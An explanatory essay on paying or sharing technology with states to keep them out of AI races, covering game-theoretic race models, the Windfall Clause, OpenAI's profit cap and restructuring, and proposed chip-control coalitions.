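In Stafford and Trager's model, both cash and technology can sustain a deal for some parameter values, while only cash can for others.

Cash is most likely to work if the laggard would keep doing research however far behind it fell. The leader could then never stop paying without loss, because the laggard's accidents and competing discoveries would always harm it. Cash can also work if the laggard would eventually give up, provided that discoveries are rare. With a 40% chance of a discovery in each round, a leader one discovery away from the lead at which the laggard gives up would expect to pay for only two or three more rounds. With a 5% chance, it would expect to pay for about twenty, which the laggard might reasonably accept.

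Sharing technology works better than paying cash when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still a long way off. Quick discoveries let a laggard that relies on cash predict fairly precisely when the payments will stop. Under a technology deal, they do not affect the gap between leader and laggard, and the sharing should last a long time because transformative AI is distant.

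Money may also suit cases where a technology deal would require the leader to give up too much. In the model, the leader always shares one old discovery for each new one, whereas the two sides can set a cash payment at any level. In the example where the penalty for losing was only 1, the laggard was willing to stand aside but the leader refused to share. A smaller cash payment might have satisfied both.

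The paper argues that letting the gap grow has another benefit. If an unforeseen event made the laggard want to race again, it would be less able to do so after years of accepting money. This makes a cash deal more robust, which benefits the leader and perhaps everyone's safety. But the laggard takes on a risk, because it will be unable to respond if the payments stop.

The leader would still have a reason to pay if a late starter could build something dangerous, as with nuclear weapons. If catching up instead took enormous stocks of chips that only the leader could supply, the laggard's position would be much closer to the illustration above, in which its threat disappears on a date both sides can predict.

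### Deals when the two sides cannot see each other's work

In the basic model, each state observes everything the other does. Stafford and Trager tested two versions in which one side was blind.

In one, the laggard can do research in secret while continuing to receive technology. It cannot use its secret discoveries extensively without revealing them, and an accident would also expose it. For some values in the model, the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader refuses to share. For others, the laggard stays honest even though nobody is checking, for example when transformative AI is many rounds away or when accidents are frequent or very harmful. The downsides of secret research then outweigh the chance of winning, especially as the laggard gets the leader's older discoveries anyway.

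In the other version, the laggard can't tell when the leader has made a discovery, so the leader promises to hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. This can work when discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, their ordinary benefits are moderate, and each is unlikely to bring transformative AI. But the deal can collapse by accident. If the leader has a run of bad luck, the laggard may catch up through the scheduled transfers until there is nothing left to share. When the next transfer doesn't arrive, the laggard can't know whether the leader has cheated.

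The authors add that a little cheating might even help, because the option of doing some secret research could persuade a reluctant laggard to join. They expect large-scale cheating to be visible in hiring and equipment purchases, but they still think real agreements will often need some way to detect cheating.

Secrecy looks worse in more recent models of AI races. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing a technology. Further development raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profits from continuing, both stop by a predictable point. If they find out slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Somewhat faster detection does not always help, because when the firms only partly trust each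 other, it can encourage each to wait for the other to stop first.

In their later paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh allowed firms to slow down and speed up again. They found that firms may restrain themselves without payment if the danger is high enough. When the danger is low, only racing is stable, and when it is intermediate, either racing or restraint can be stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

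These findings are consistent with Stafford and Trager's. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms receive nothing for holding back, so a firm that cheats has no payments to lose. A laggard in a technology deal would lose a steady supply of discoveries if its rival caught it cheating, which gives it a reason to comply even under weak monitoring. Both sets of findings suggest that secrecy is most damaging when one side can gain a decisive lead before the other notices.

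Inspections could also make the race more dangerous by revealing that the rivals are close. In the model from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), states that learn they are close cut back drastically on safety to win, while states that learn they are far apart compete less. Public knowledge of each side's abilities usually lowers the risk of disaster in this model, except in a race where even a small lead makes victory very likely. Some people expect a race to transformative AI to work this way.

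### Helping a rival keep up can raise or lower the danger

A technology deal keeps the laggard closer to the leader than a cash deal would. If the deal collapses, the race resumes with both states more capable. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a companion model of whether this makes a disaster more likely.

In this model, two states compete to be the first to successfully use a powerful but dangerous technology. In each round, each state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. The more capable version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The payoff is 0 for victory, −1 for disaster and −e for defeat, where e is called the enmity between the states. The model assumes that e is below 1, so each state would rather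 lose than suffer the disaster.

If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning, the laggard waits. It starts taking risks only once it has caught up, so helping it catch up makes a disaster more likely. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on technology it does not yet understand. Catching up then makes it more careful, because it can achieve the same performance more safely. The leader may also take greater risks against a reckless laggard, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

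The effect of a technology deal on safety therefore depends on how hostile the rivals are and how close their abilities are. Two bitter rivals with similar abilities might be safer if the one behind caught up, while a less hostile pair might be safer if the gap remained. Stafford and colleagues warn outsiders against trying to manage the gap on this basis. They suggest it may be better to reduce the hostility, which in their model never increases the risk of disaster and often lowers it.

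Sharing safety knowledge as a form of payment can also backfire, because states may be willing to use more powerful versions of a technology once it is safer. In one example with fairly low enmity, neither side uses the most powerful version at any stage shown if it has more than about a 20% chance of causing disaster each time a state deploys it. Between about 17% and 20%, they use it only if the laggard catches up. Below 17%, they use it at every stage. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Larger improvements do reduce the danger. Smaller ones are more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states are then already using their riskiest technology.

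These results, like the record of civilian nuclear aid, cast doubt on the assumption in *The IAEA Solution* that discoveries the leader has already tested are harmless in the laggard's hands. A leader in AI would have to find discoveries valuable enough to keep the laggard in the deal without bringing it much closer to what it has promised not to build. The model includes only one kind of knowledge, so it cannot show whether such discoveries exist.

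### Nobody is paid after the finish line

The technology deal ends when the leader reaches transformative AI. The leader does not share its last discovery, and neither state has any further decisions to make. From then on, the winner collects its gain in every round and the loser suffers its penalty. The model therefore explains why a leader might keep sharing until it reaches transformative AI, but not why it would share what that AI produces.

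The laggard still keeps the benefits of the discoveries it has already received. In the paper's example, the leader makes ten more discoveries on average before the race ends and shares nine of them. Each is worth 0.45 per round to the laggard, so together they bring in about 4.05 per round, just enough to offset the penalty of 4. But there is a 41% chance that transformative AI arrives within five discoveries, in which case the shared ones would bring in at most 1.8 per round. The laggard may accept anyway, since racing from a gap of 2 would usually end in defeat too.

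Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that the nuclear powers agreed to share civilian technology because several other states were close to building bombs, and that most other states accepted because they were not too close to building their own. They acknowledge that the nuclear powers already had the weapon when they made the bargain, and treat this as a simplified case of the same strategic problem. But the difference matters to a state wondering whether it will receive anything after the race. The nuclear powers still had a reason to cooperate after getting the bomb, because they feared latecomers, but the winner of an AI race in the model has no such reason, because the loser can do nothing more.

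Other models suggest that much depends on whether rivals compete for the prize or share it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares AI companies that race with companies that coordinate. In its baseline calculation, removing the contest for the prize closes over 90% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between the two cases, though the figure depends on assumptions about the size of the prize and how fast the companies would race. If states behave similarly, a believable promise to divide the prize would slow them down considerably.

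Such a promise is easy to write into a model. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the first player to deploy artificial general intelligence expects to receive:

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

In this formula, V is the value of the technology, S is the share that goes to the other player, and π is the chance that the AI does what its makers intend. D is the damage from a catastrophe if it doesn't, and I is the cost of deployment. The paper predicts that S will be close to zero, since the winner takes nearly everything. If S were one half, the winner and loser would get equal shares. But the winner would have to hand over the loser's half after winning, when the loser would be least able to enforce the transfer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies Powell's reasoning to a United States with overwhelming AI power, and warns that even substantial commitments might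 not outweigh what the country could gain by exploiting its advantage.

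## The Windfall Clause and OpenAI's profit cap

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract in which an AI company agrees to give part of its profits to good causes around the world if those profits ever reach an unprecedented share of world output. The aim is to secure a promise to share the gains from transformative AI before anyone knows who will win the race to build it. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019 and replaced it in 2025.

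### How much a company would owe

The clause works like a progressive income tax. Each year the company compares its pre-tax profits with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces that year. It owes nothing on the first slice of profit and a rising share of each further slice. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration:

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Share of that slice the company gives away |
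|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output would be $268 trillion by one forecast. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. Shared equally among ten billion people, that would come to about $49 each.

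The 1% rate is close to what large American companies already give to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below a typical corporate tax rate. The small early payments are meant to give the company and the recipients some practice, and to help show a court later that the company intended to be bound.

When the proposal appeared, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm that earned enough to owe anything. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06% of world output. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, has since passed the first threshold. In November 2026 it reported quarterly net income of $65.3 billion. Four such quarters would make $261 billion, or about 0.21% of a world output of roughly $125 trillion. Nvidia has not signed a Windfall Clause, but if it had, it would owe 1% of the $136 billion above the threshold, or about $1.4 billion.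 It would owe slightly more in practice, because the clause counts profits before tax. Its profits would have to grow almost fivefold before the 20% rate applied.

### Why signing early is cheap

A company that signs the Windfall Clause long before it earns a windfall promises money it will probably never have. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of reaching the profits in their example by 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion every year forever. They discount future payments by 10% a year, a typical rate for internet companies. The promise would cost about $65 billion in 2019 if the windfall were certain, but a 1% chance reduces that to $649 million. Gilead, a drug company and the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave about two thirds of that amount that year.

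In return, the company might find it easier to recruit researchers and keep customers. Governments might also be less inclined to seize or heavily tax a company that had already promised to share its gains.

By the same calculation, the promise would cost about $4.9 trillion if the company knew that the payments would start this year. O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive because a company with a clear prospect of a windfall is much less likely to sign.

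One objection is that a promise that costs firms so little must be worth little to everyone else. *The Windfall Clause* replies that the public should not discount distant benefits as steeply as investors do, and that people may fear AI less if they know they will get a share. The clause would also suit a state deciding whether to hold back, because it pays most in the futures where AI makes other countries rich, which is when the state would give up the most by holding back.

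### Holding the company to its word

The company would sign the clause with a distributor, an organization that receives and spends the money. If the distributor takes on duties in return, such as preparing aid programmes, the clause is an ordinary contract. Even a promise of a gift could be binding, because American courts often enforce pledges to charities. California and New York also require that somebody has acted on the pledge, and O'Keefe and colleagues think setting up the distributor would meet this requirement.

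Shareholders might object that the directors had no right to give away so much. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, corporate gifts must be reasonable, and courts have used the tax-law limit of 10% of income as a guide. *The Windfall Clause* argues that a court should look at the promise's expected cost on the day it was signed. It compares the promise to the stock options that Facebook granted its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5 billion, but they were probably reasonable pay at the time. In a talk on the project, O'Keefe noted that courts had upheld corporate giving in all seven cases where shareholders challenged it, though those cases concerned far smaller gifts.

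A company facing a bill of hundreds of billions of dollars would look for ways to avoid paying. It might move its profits to a subsidiary, so the clause would have to count the profits of the whole group. It might sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit. It might pay the money out as dividends first, though the law requires companies to allow for their debts before paying dividends. The Windfall Clause report predicts that other loopholes will remain.

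They also worry that investors would prefer companies that had not signed, which could help a less generous company win. A signatory could offer new investors shares with first claim on any windfall. That would protect its ability to raise money, but the windfall's intended recipients would be paid only after those investors.

Enforcement is even harder, because a company that owed large sums would be one of the most powerful organizations in the world. It might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, or use its AI to win every lawsuit. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with wide reach, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to the same AI. O'Keefe said in the talk that he did not expect the project to solve this problem.

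### A model of when companies would sign

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied whether companies would sign a windfall clause and whether it would make an AI race safer. They adapted a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each company has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's s is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the companies, as in the earlier model of two rival states.

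If the companies know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the winner's safety is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is at least e. Races are therefore most dangerous when they are close (small Δ) or when losing is very bad (large e).

The clause gives a share τ of the prize to good causes. Let w measure how much a company dislikes this, from 0 if it values the donations as highly as its own profits to 1 if it considers them no better than a disaster. The clause has two effects:

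- It multiplies everyone's payoffs by 1 − τw, because the donations are worth less to the companies than the profits.
- It multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τw), because winners and losers both value the donations and so have less to fight over.

For example, with an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 and no clause, the chance of avoiding disaster is 40%. If a clause gives away half the prize and w is 0.2, enmity falls to about 0.28 and the chance rises to 72%. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 despite the donation, because disaster is much less likely.

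In the model, the clause takes effect only after every competitor has signed, so no company has to bind itself alone. The paper's standard case has two companies, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2. Before they know who is ahead, both companies would gain from pledging the entire prize if w is at most about 0.4. Companies are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, for instance because it has more competitors.

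Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, although the leader would want to reduce its pledge. But under the model's equations, a leader whose lead is at least e would avoid disaster without any clause, so it would gain nothing by giving money away. In the standard case, this happens 56% of the time. If both companies had pledged the whole prize and w were 0.4, the leader would be better off without the clause 72% of the time. A smaller pledge could persuade some of these leaders to stay, but not those that are already safe.

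A company that is far ahead therefore has the most reason to leave. Similarly, the leader in Stafford and Trager's model stops paying cash once its rival falls too far behind. The windfall model also assumes that the winner pays what it owes, so it cannot be used to test the worry about enforcement.

### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It soon needed billions of dollars for computing power, so in 2019 it created a company that could accept investment but limited what investors could earn. OpenAI (2019) capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said it expected lower caps in later rounds. Any returns above the caps would belong to the nonprofit, which controlled the company.

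O'Keefe described the arrangement as somewhat similar to the Windfall Clause. The main difference is that the clause depends on a company's profits relative to the world economy, whereas the cap depended on what each investor had earned. OpenAI also wrote that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor. According to an online post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, chief executive Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to single digits, apparently for new investors. A lower cap would have sent more money to the nonprofit. But in 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would double about every four years, so investors who waited could collect far more before the nonprofit received anything.

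In May 2025 Altman told employees that OpenAI would abolish the cap and give everyone ordinary shares. He argued in his letter (OpenAI, 2025) that the cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. He added that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars for computing and might eventually need trillions. Fortune (2025) reported that he also said better access to capital would make it easier to buy other companies.

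OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had turned the company down because of its unusual structure. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* points out that this contradicted a Bloomberg report that a recent funding round was oversubscribed.

The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025, after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It also kept the power to appoint the company's board. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

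### What the nonprofit gave up

The exchange helps the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well and costs it a great deal if OpenAI does extremely well. Suppose the investors' and employees' caps had added up to $500 billion. This figure is invented, because the caps varied and OpenAI did not publish them all.

| Total OpenAI eventually pays its owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
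|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The right to extra shares would narrow the gap in the last row. Even so, the restructuring gave up the most in futures where AI becomes enormously profitable, which are the futures the cap was meant for. In 2020 Altman said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might capture almost unlimited value, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, quotes the remark in *An Open Letter*.

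In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI's nonprofit had held most of the rights to the future profits of a company worth over $500 billion. He compared the final terms to a mugger settling for half of a victim's money.

Other critics asked why investors would care about removing a cap that would affect them only if OpenAI succeeded on a huge scale. This objection is strongest for the early investors, whose returns were limited to 100 times their money. Altman's point about competition and the need for capital is stronger for investors with single-digit caps, who would reach them well before OpenAI dominated the world economy. But his point does not explain why OpenAI had to remove the cap entirely rather than set a higher one for new investors.

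The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. At the end of 2025 it held about $140 billion in OpenAI shares and $27 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of those holdings. In December 2026, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

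Most of the Foundation's wealth is in shares, which it would have to sell or borrow against to fund large grants. A stock market listing would make the shares easier to sell, but in September 2026 Altman ruled one out for that year, citing safety (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). One critic asks whether the Foundation is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", as quoted in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

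### Could such pledges pay for restraint?

The intended beneficiaries of these promises had no part in making them. Under its 2019 structure, OpenAI promised returns above the profit cap to its own nonprofit, and when it wanted new terms it negotiated with investors and two American state officials. Foreign governments had no contract to enforce. The Windfall Clause could offer more protection, since O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting some or all individuals challenge the distributor's decisions in court. A government that had given up advanced AI in expectation of the money would still need a specific right to a defined share.

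Neither promise sets conditions for recipients. One version of the clause, the Windfall Trust, would resemble a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. People would get the same amount whether or not their government held back from advanced AI, so the payments would not make restraint more attractive. The OpenAI Foundation chose its own priorities, and *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society against AI's risks. A distributor could pay only countries that held back, but somebody would then have to define restraint and verify it.

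The payments would also be too small. In the first section's ten-year example, a state one tenth the size of the payer needed about 8% of the payer's output. If the payer produced a quarter of world output, that would be 2% of world output. The $488 billion in O'Keefe and colleagues' example is less than 0.2% of world output. Even a company whose profits equalled a tenth of world output would owe 1.8% of world output, and the clause would spread that money over the whole world.

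The company's home government could also tax the money first. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a private contract cannot override taxes. They would let a fair global tax replace the clause, but not a poorly designed national one, and they suggest that an independent body could judge whether a tax qualifies. Governments would not have to accept its decision, and O'Keefe noted in the talk that they tend to spend tax revenue on their own voters. The home government could also use sanctions to block payments to a rival, even if the company wanted to pay. The clause therefore depends on enforcement by a state that may prefer to keep the money at home.

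Public wealth funds would put governments in charge from the start. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss one such fund, a "Sovereign Automation Fund" that would buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends to its members, who could in principle include everyone in the world. It would start paying earlier than the Windfall Clause, but buying a meaningful stake would be very expensive and company directors would probably resist. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund for the United States that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI. The returns could go directly to citizens, which would leave out people in the countries that would need to be paid for holding back from advanced AI.

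## Proposals for a coalition that shares AI with members who accept limits

Some proposals would have governments share AI's benefits within a group whose members all accept limits on dangerous AI. States outside the group would lose access to the benefits and, in some versions, to the chips they need to build frontier AI themselves. The Windfall Clause and OpenAI's profit cap set no conditions for the countries that might receive the money.

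Three proposals set out fairly specific terms. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) outlines a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import large numbers of the most advanced chips only if a new International AI Agency found that it regulated frontier AI properly. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries.

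| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The states that gain most from frontier AI | Mostly the members themselves, who buy their own chips | Nobody directly, though members give up some trade with outsiders |
| What members get | Cheaper access to AI models, help adapting them, computing power to run them, training or cash | Permission to buy advanced chips in large numbers | Access to other members' markets |
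| What members accept | Safety rules for frontier AI on their territory, and controls on exports to non-members | Similar safety rules, and tracking of advanced chips | International standards for overseeing civilian AI |
| What happens to a member that breaks the rules | It risks expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software | It gets no new chips until it complies again | Other members stop buying goods made with its AI |

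### What members would give up

Members of all three groups could still develop and use advanced AI as long as they regulated it. Under Chips for Peace, governments would test frontier systems for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Systems without such abilities would fall outside the agreement. Developers could release many of the others with safeguards, and only some would face tighter restrictions. Under Belfield's plan, companies would first have to tell their government about large training runs. Later, the riskiest runs might need government approval in advance, as rocket launches do.

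Regulating AI costs a country much less than giving it up. In the first section's ten-year example, where the payer grew by 20% a year, a state one tenth its size needed about 8% of the payer's output to go without AI. Suppose instead that safety rules delay AI by one year, so the smaller state grows by 2% that year and by 20% a year afterward. Its output would stay about 15% below what it could have been, so it would need only about 1.5% of the payer's output each year. The payer's economy would end up about 12 times the size of the recipient's, rather than 50 times, so the recipient would be much better able to respond to a missed payment.

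That estimate assumes the rules cause only a short delay. If governments barred some valuable class of AI for many years because they judged it too dangerous, the price would climb back towards 8%. A coalition might therefore easily afford moderate safety rules but find it very hard to pay for a long ban.

### Chips as reward and punishment

Both chip-based plans depend on a supply chain that a few friendly countries control. O'Keefe reports that the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of its value. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Many steps in the chip supply chain have three or fewer manufacturers, which Belfield compares with the nuclear trade, where each export-controlled item has between six and 59.

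Chips also go out of date within a few years, so even a country with a stockpile would have to keep buying to stay at the frontier. The coalition could therefore stop supplying a member that broke the rules and resume once it complied.

Belfield would begin with a registry of who owns each advanced chip, and thinks reports from six large companies could be enough to set it up. Later, owners would have to account for missing chips, and auditors would check random samples. Manufacturers might also build in features that confirm a chip's location or limit how it can work with other chips. Only about one in 400,000 chips is advanced enough to need these controls, so they would not apply to ordinary electronics.

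A country that lost its supply would still have the chips and models it already owned. Belfield also assumes that frontier AI will keep needing rapidly growing amounts of computing power, and accepts that the plan would make much less sense if better algorithms or new ways of spreading training across many sites changed that. There is already some evidence against this assumption. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral as developers that came close to the frontier at much lower cost.

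Another weakness of the Secure Chips Agreement as a reward for restraint is that, like Article IV of the nuclear treaty, it mainly gives members permission to buy technology. That permission is worth a lot to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which import many advanced chips and, Belfield expects, would resent the conditions. A country that can't afford a large data centre would gain very little.

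### Who could punish the payer

O'Keefe worries about recipients that leave the coalition and keep the chips or models it has shared. Providers can avoid losing a model this way by keeping it on their own computers and letting recipients use it over the internet. This lets them cut off any recipient that cheats, but they could also cut off a country that has kept its promises. T7, a network of think tanks that advises the G7 governments, writes in *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) that access to AI "remains fragile and reversible". It recommends legally binding rights of access and clauses that guarantee continued service.

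Chips for Peace would expel members that broke its safety standards, but it sets no separate penalty for a rich member that stopped paying. Expelling the United States would be difficult, since American companies design most of the chips and run most of the leading models. The other chip-producing countries would have some leverage, because American companies also depend on their factories and machines. O'Keefe suggests that these allies may want formal procedures to restrain the group's more powerful members. A poor recipient has nothing similar to withhold, so it would have to hope that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would press the United States to keep paying.

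The certification plan would let more countries impose penalties, because any member that imports goods can refuse them. It follows a method that governments already use against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then become wary of doing business with them.

Trade penalties work best against small economies. Most countries could stop buying from a small uncertified state at little cost, but refusing American or Chinese goods would hurt them badly. The penalty grows as AI spreads. Once most companies use AI somewhere in their work, a ban on goods made with a country's AI would cover nearly everything it exports, as well as many products from other countries that contain its parts. That threat would be frightening, but governments might hesitate to carry it out. The plan also covers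 only civilian AI, so a country could keep its certificate while its armed forces built any AI they wanted.

### A framework that starts from poorer countries

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent of the main designs and comes from researchers working with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It aims to redistribute AI's economic gains, transfer technology and skills, and stop the spread of dangerous capabilities. It focuses on countries in the Global South and sets out what they would need before they could make good use of the benefits.

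A workshop connected with the project made more detailed proposals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) recommends a shared public stock of data, models and software that countries could adapt for health care, farming or schools. India could host the first hub on government supercomputers and offer computing time to partner countries, bearing some of the cost itself. The workshop also suggested pooling AI patents, as drug companies have done with some medicines. These proposals rely on licensing terms and built-in safeguards to prevent misuse, without any threat to cut anyone off.

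Open models, which anyone can download, are an important part of the workshop's plan. A recipient can keep using one even if the provider changes its mind, which removes much of the danger of depending on a foreign supplier. For the same reason, nobody can take the model back from a government that misuses it. Open models also make a poor reward for restraint, because countries that accept no limits can download them too.

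### Sharing as a trade between self-interested states

A leading state may have selfish reasons to share. If other countries prevent dangerous AI on their territory, its own citizens are safer. If its rivals stay further behind, it has more time to test its systems before releasing them. American aid to Western Europe after the Second World War is often cited as a precedent, since it rebuilt the recipients' economies and gave the United States stronger allies and new customers.

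Dennis and colleagues argue that sharing could also make states less likely to race by reducing what they expect to lose if they come second. In an invented example, a state can spend 10 to enter a race for a prize of 100, with a one in five chance of winning. On average it would gain 10 after subtracting what it spent. If its rival offers 15 for staying out, the state does better by accepting, provided it thinks the rival is more than two thirds likely to pay.

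The result changes if the rival promises to share with the loser whether or not the loser raced. The state can then race for the prize and still collect its share if it loses, so it would need a promise of at least 50 to stay out. The danger of the race itself would lower both figures, but the state would still stay out for a much smaller share if that share depended on restraint. That is a strong argument for putting conditions on benefits, even though unconditional sharing may be fairer.

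Conditions can also encourage a government to speed up its AI development first, so that it has more to give up in exchange for benefits. The ozone fund's cut-off date for new factories would be hard to copy, because it is harder to establish when an AI programme began than when a factory was built.

A major power would probably want more than money or cheap access. If China stopped developing its most advanced AI in return for benefits that the United States could withdraw, it would have little assurance of keeping them once the United States was far ahead. To persuade China, the United States might have to share some of its power, for example by giving China a copy of its best model or a say in when to use that model. That would reduce the lead that the deal was meant to secure.

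Some technologies could help a rival feel safer without giving it much power to attack. Examples include tools that find and repair weaknesses in computer networks or detect disease outbreaks early. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States already shares data on satellite positions with China, because a collision in orbit would harm both countries.

### Five problems with sharing

Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing could be unnecessary, impossible to arrange, dangerous, in conflict with other goals, or coercive. They do not think any of these concerns rules out benefit sharing, but each affects whether a coalition could offer it in exchange for restraint.

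Sharing AI through a coalition would be redundant if markets spread its gains quickly on their own. There is some evidence that they do. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 model, and the price of using leading models was falling fast. But moderate use of one leading model still cost about $18 a month, or 9% of average monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's population also had no reliable internet connection.

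If anyone can buy a benefit cheaply, access to it doesn't reward members for accepting limits, so a coalition must keep something valuable from outsiders. The more it withholds, the less it can claim to be spreading AI's benefits around the world.

Arranging the transfers would also be difficult. Recipients have reason to doubt larger promises, given rich countries' record on aid. Many benefits are useful only in combination, since data is little use without chips, or chips without reliable electricity. Governments would have to agree on whether to divide the benefits equally among countries, by population, or by need.

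Sharing AI can put powerful systems within reach of more people who might misuse them, and it can create new competitors who feel pressure to skip safety tests. Dennis and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could check whether customers are training high-risk models. Such checks would help with shared data centres, but not with a model that the recipient has already copied.

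The leading states' other goals, especially staying ahead of rivals, may discourage them from sharing AI's benefits. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most to national power. That is also when other states give up the most by holding back, so the benefits could stop when those states most need compensation.

A leading state could coerce others before any deal exists by restricting trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread, then offering to lift the restrictions in return for concessions. It could also offer generous terms at first and later exploit the dependence they create. Once a country's hospitals, tax offices and businesses rely on a foreign AI system, the provider can threaten to switch it off unless the government adopts some unrelated policy. If the provider does withdraw, a country that planned around the benefits may be worse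 off than if it had never joined.

Dennis and colleagues list a ban on developing competing models as one of the conditions that could undermine a recipient's independence. In a deal that shares AI gains in return for restraint, that ban might be exactly what the provider wants. It could protect the world from a dangerous system or protect an American company from a competitor, and recipients would find it hard to tell which the provider intended.

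### Avoiding dependence

Wiaterek and Snoeij think a scheme designed around American strategic interests might help poorer countries in the short term but would further concentrate power in the United States and China. They suggest that countries with bargaining power should demand better terms. India is their main example because it is the largest open market for the big technology companies and was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. It could ask for the means to build frontier AI as well as access to it. But a country that obtained those means could more easily drop its limits later, which O'Keefe wants the coalition to prevent.

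Middle powers could also build frontier AI together. The memo from the Paris Peace Forum says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and that Europe plans to spend more than €20 billion on large AI computing centres. It warns that the chance to catch up is shrinking as costs rise. Success would give these countries a fallback if an American-led coalition broke its promises, and would also add another developer to the race.

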